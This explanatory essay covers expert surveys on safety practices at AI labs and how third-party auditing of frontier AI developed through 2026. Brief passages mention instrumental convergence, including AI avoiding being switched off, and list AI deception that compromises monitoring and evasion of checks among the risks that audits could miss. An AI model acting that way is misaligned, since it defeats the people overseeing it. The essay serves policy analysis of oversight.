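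Ojanen and colleagues also asked separately how desirable and how likely various outcomes were. These are some of the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Outcome | Desirable | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for citizens to take part in EU decisions on AI | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
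| Severe restrictions on larger models | 3.33 | 2.68 |

The gap was widest for the two most popular outcomes, including citizen participation, which a few of the 2023 respondents had suggested adding to that survey's list. The 2023 survey measured only something like the first column. Asking "how likely is it that labs will do this?" after each statement would have taken little effort and shown whether the experts who agreed with a practice also expected labs to adopt it.

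The researchers tried to find conflict but found more consensus, "or at least neutrality", than they had expected. Their measure made consensus easier to find because it combined neighboring answers, so 82% choosing "neutral" or "unlikely" counted as a high level of consensus. In the second round, they gave participants only general findings from the first and let new people join, so the agreement did not come from experts adjusting to one another's ratings.

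### Ranking the priorities

In the first European round, 21 people ranked five aspects of AI governance, with 1 as the most important. The 2023 survey had no such ranking. If a group has no shared priorities, each item should have an average rank of about 3, for a total of about 63. The actual totals ranged from 59 for transparent and fair systems to 66 for citizen participation, with evaluating and restricting advanced models at 63.

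Those totals are nearly identical, but the rankings behind them are very different. At least a quarter of the group ranked transparency and fairness first, and at least a quarter ranked it last. At least half ranked the safety of advanced models third, which suggests that most people saw it as worthwhile but not as the main issue.

A ranking of the 2023 practices might have come out as flat as the European panel's, although a few measures were clear favorites in the combinations that experts preferred in the 2024 survey. The difference could be that the 2024 experts were choosing among practices, while the European panel was weighing broad goals that reflect people's politics. European respondents also said some rankings were difficult because several options seemed equally important, and the researchers dropped rankings from the second round. They discarded one rating question because some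 people had treated it as a ranking.

### Would less safety-minded experts agree?

All of these surveys recruited people who already worked on AI policy or risk, or at least had a reason to think about it. Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts gives some idea of what experts outside this group think. In that survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. The experts who were least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned.

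Learning the arguments may make people more concerned, or people who find the subject silly may not read about it. Either way, the result supports the worry that GovAI's selection favored safety-minded people. The 78% suggests a wider sample would still contain plenty of support for precautions in general. But Field asked about concern, and someone concerned about catastrophe can still object to a particular audit or a halt in training.

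## How far does the agreement carry into practice?

Schuett and colleagues encouraged each AGI lab to compare its own practices with the survey's fifty statements and fix any major gaps. They asked labs to follow through on plans for third-party audits, and to keep developing tests for dangerous capabilities while working out what to do when a test finds one. Their most specific advice was about risk management, which they thought labs needed to improve. They asked labs to seriously consider an internal audit team, a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and a customized enterprise risk management framework.

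The survey paper also makes suggestions for regulators and standards bodies. For example, the European bodies writing a risk management standard for the AI Act could include risk assessments before training, which most respondents supported.

### The missing evidence about what labs were doing

One of the Unjournal's evaluators questioned the conclusion that labs need better risk management. The ratings support the premise that experts think labs should have a certain practice, but not the other two premises the conclusion needs: that the experts are right, and that labs don't already follow the practice well enough.

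For the third premise, Schuett and colleagues relied mostly on a reasonable guess. They acknowledged that it was often unclear which practices a lab followed, but thought it unlikely that any lab followed all fifty well enough. Their discussion addresses whether labs followed fewer than twenty of the fifty practices, and for some of these they found no public information.

A lack of public information is weak evidence that a lab isn't doing something. For example, the survey team found no public statement that Anthropic monitored how people used its models, but strongly suspected that it did. Finding no sign of a chief risk officer is stronger evidence, because companies usually announce their senior executives. A lab could more easily have an internal audit team without outsiders knowing.

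The second premise is also weakest for risk management, where a quarter of respondents had no opinion on the standard framework. None of the four structures the authors recommended had a mean rating above 1.39, the average for the whole list. The recommendation therefore came more from an apparent gap at the labs than from unusually strong support from the experts. That's a sensible way to set priorities, but it depends on good evidence of the gap.

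Better evidence came three years later, when seven reviewers graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They criticized Google DeepMind for having no clear decision-making authority on safety and no internal or external audit mechanism, and the report recommended that it appoint an executive risk officer. They found that xAI had no advisory, audit or oversight body. So the 2023 conclusion looks right for at least some companies. But the index relies mainly on public information and companies' own answers, which the institute couldn't verify. Two of the reviewers, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, had also answered the 2023 survey.

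### What the workshop participants saw as the obstacles

The 21 experts at the authors' workshop in May 2023 spent an hour discussing why best practices had not emerged and what might help. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what others said but not reveal who said it. One participant distinguished obstacles to working out the best practices from obstacles to getting labs to adopt them.

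The first group included the lack of criteria for judging audits and the fact that many existing initiatives did not address the specific problems of AGI labs. The second included antitrust law, liability and the incentive to race.

Participants proposed a detailed study of what labs were already doing, which would have provided the missing evidence. They also stressed enforcement. One suggestion was for an outside auditor to check that labs followed the agreed practices and to speak openly about any concerns. Others wanted binding regulation or more public pressure.

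Auditing was therefore both a practice that 50 of 51 respondents supported and a possible way to enforce the other practices. The record of audits since then is a good test of how much that agreement settled.

### Turning one sentence into a specification

The survey's statement on audits was eleven words long, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) takes more than 110 pages to describe what such an audit should involve. Three of its 48 authors, Noemi Dreksler, Markus Anderljung and Jonas Freund (formerly Schuett), also co-wrote the survey. Several others work for organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could get more work if audits became common.

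They define an audit as a rigorous outside check of a company's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices, using information that isn't public. This is much broader than an audit of one model. They argue that a model audit can be accurate and still mislead people about the company, for several reasons:

- The company may have other versions of the model with weaker safeguards.
- It may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit.
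- A model that is safe in a chat window may cause harm when it controls a long chain of software tools.
- The public product may be secure while the model's weights are easy to steal, and a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This is a good argument, but the 98% support for model audits doesn't automatically extend to these broader audits. A separate, optional survey statement on auditing a lab's governance had a mean score of about 1.3, compared with 1.80 for model audits.

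The recommended timing of audits also changed. The 2023 statement called for an audit before deployment, but AI companies update their systems so often that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose thorough reviews of governance once or twice a year, extra reviews after major events such as a release, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. They also propose that an audit's conclusions expire when the conditions they depend on no longer hold.

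They also define four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, and some internal information | Intentional concealment, and systems outside the audit | $300,000–$600,000 |
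| 2 | Months | Some access to models' internals, safety documents and interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

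Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now.

Two people who agreed with the 2023 statement could have been imagining different things, one a three-week test and the other a permanent team of inspectors. Money is probably not the main difficulty, since even several million dollars a year is little for a company that trains leading models. Time may matter more, because a company that had to finish a new level 2 audit before every release would wait months each time. The survey had no question about whether respondents would accept that delay. Keeping the same auditor would shorten it, because the auditor would already know the company.

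### The same obstacles, three years later

Most of the workshop's worries apply to audits, and some have changed since 2023. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, frontier AI auditing still lacked widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria. They also share the workshop's concern about racing. If only some companies are audited, those companies bear the cost and the others gain an advantage.

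An audit could create evidence against a lab, as workshop participants feared. Brundage and colleagues argue that it could also help with liability, by documenting that people took reasonable care when they decided to use a system. But a small auditing firm might turn down the riskiest systems for fear of being sued by a company that disputes its findings. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

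Antitrust law is probably less of a problem for audits than for direct cooperation between labs, because an auditor doesn't compete with the companies it examines. However, an auditor that works for several labs might pass information between them, even by accident.

### What outside testing looked like by mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had let outsiders test their flagship models before release. The Chinese company Z.ai said it had not commissioned any such tests, and the institute found no details of outside testing at the other four.

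The index also covers a practice closer to an audit, in which a company commissions outside experts to check its own safety evaluations. It reports no mention of this for any of the nine flagship models. Such checks had happened elsewhere, though. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first level 1 audits.

The terms of the tests limited what outsiders could do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before a release was between two and three weeks. Both offer to pay testers and said that payment doesn't depend on the results. But each company has the final say over how its own reports describe the findings, and OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing.

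OpenAI also said that external tests had finished only after broad use of the model inside the company. These tests count as testing "before deploying" only if internal use isn't deployment, which the survey's statement on audits didn't address. Most people who answered another statement, though, wanted labs to treat internal use and deployment similarly. The four leading companies were doing roughly what respondents wanted if the audit statement is read leniently. On a strict reading, an audit means independent verification of a company's safety claims, and the index found no evidence that any of the nine companies had done this for its flagship model.

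### OpenAI's changing plans

OpenAI had announced its plan for audits before the survey, and it has since described in much more detail how outside assessment should work. Its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (June 2023), written for a US government agency, still had a section on open questions about independent assessments. In November 2025, OpenAI published information about the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers, and in May 2026 it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. According to OpenAI's summary of the playbook in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, assessors should disclose which system they tested, the tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they had, and how they checked the results. With those details, readers can tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the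 ability or because the testers didn't try hard enough.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work in September 2026. Under these principles, the company would get time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit as soon as they read about it. It makes less sense for a finding about the company's conduct, such as a skipped safety test, because it would mostly protect the company's reputation.

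A top OpenAI executive also endorsed a plan to require third-party safety reviews for AI companies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A legal requirement would reduce the incentive to race, since a company's rivals would face the same costs and delays.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further on 12 September, when he promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. He was matching a pledge by Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The rules cover many of the subjects that the January proposal said an audit agreement should settle: conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for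 people who change employers, disputes, conversations with staff and publication.

The pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do this without being forced, but agreed that the pilot fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September.

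### What remains in dispute

Some laws and codes now settle questions that the survey left open, though not all in the same way. In Illinois, SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

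The Illinois audit checks whether a company has met its obligations under the law, which center on a safety framework that the company writes itself. A company with a vague framework might pass easily. The audit is also annual, so a company could release several models between audits. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to the 2023 statement. Companies that sign it must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort.

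Paying auditors is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, and cite Enron, the energy company whose auditors failed to stop its accounting fraud. Financial auditors often have to limit the share of their income that comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. That would be difficult in AI, which has only a handful of leading companies to audit. Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. Government inspectors would avoid the problem, but the researchers doubt that most governments could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. They prefer private auditors under a public body that could take away their accreditation.

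There is also no agreement on what should happen after a bad audit, which the 2023 statement left open. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to recommend fixes and look mainly to customers, insurers and regulators to pressure companies.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. An auditor would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without help from AI. If they couldn't explain it well enough, work on it would stop until they could. Gillian Hadfield, one of the survey's named respondents, and her co-authors note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and know of no published audit scheme for frontier AI that makes further work depend on whether the people responsible understand what they are building.

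This would catch a problem that a model audit could miss, since a model might pass every test even if nobody at the company fully understood how it was built. But the evidence that people are reviewing AI-written code less closely is still incomplete. Bodkin and colleagues measured the decline in review in open-source AI projects, but for the leading labs they rely mainly on what the companies and their employees have said.
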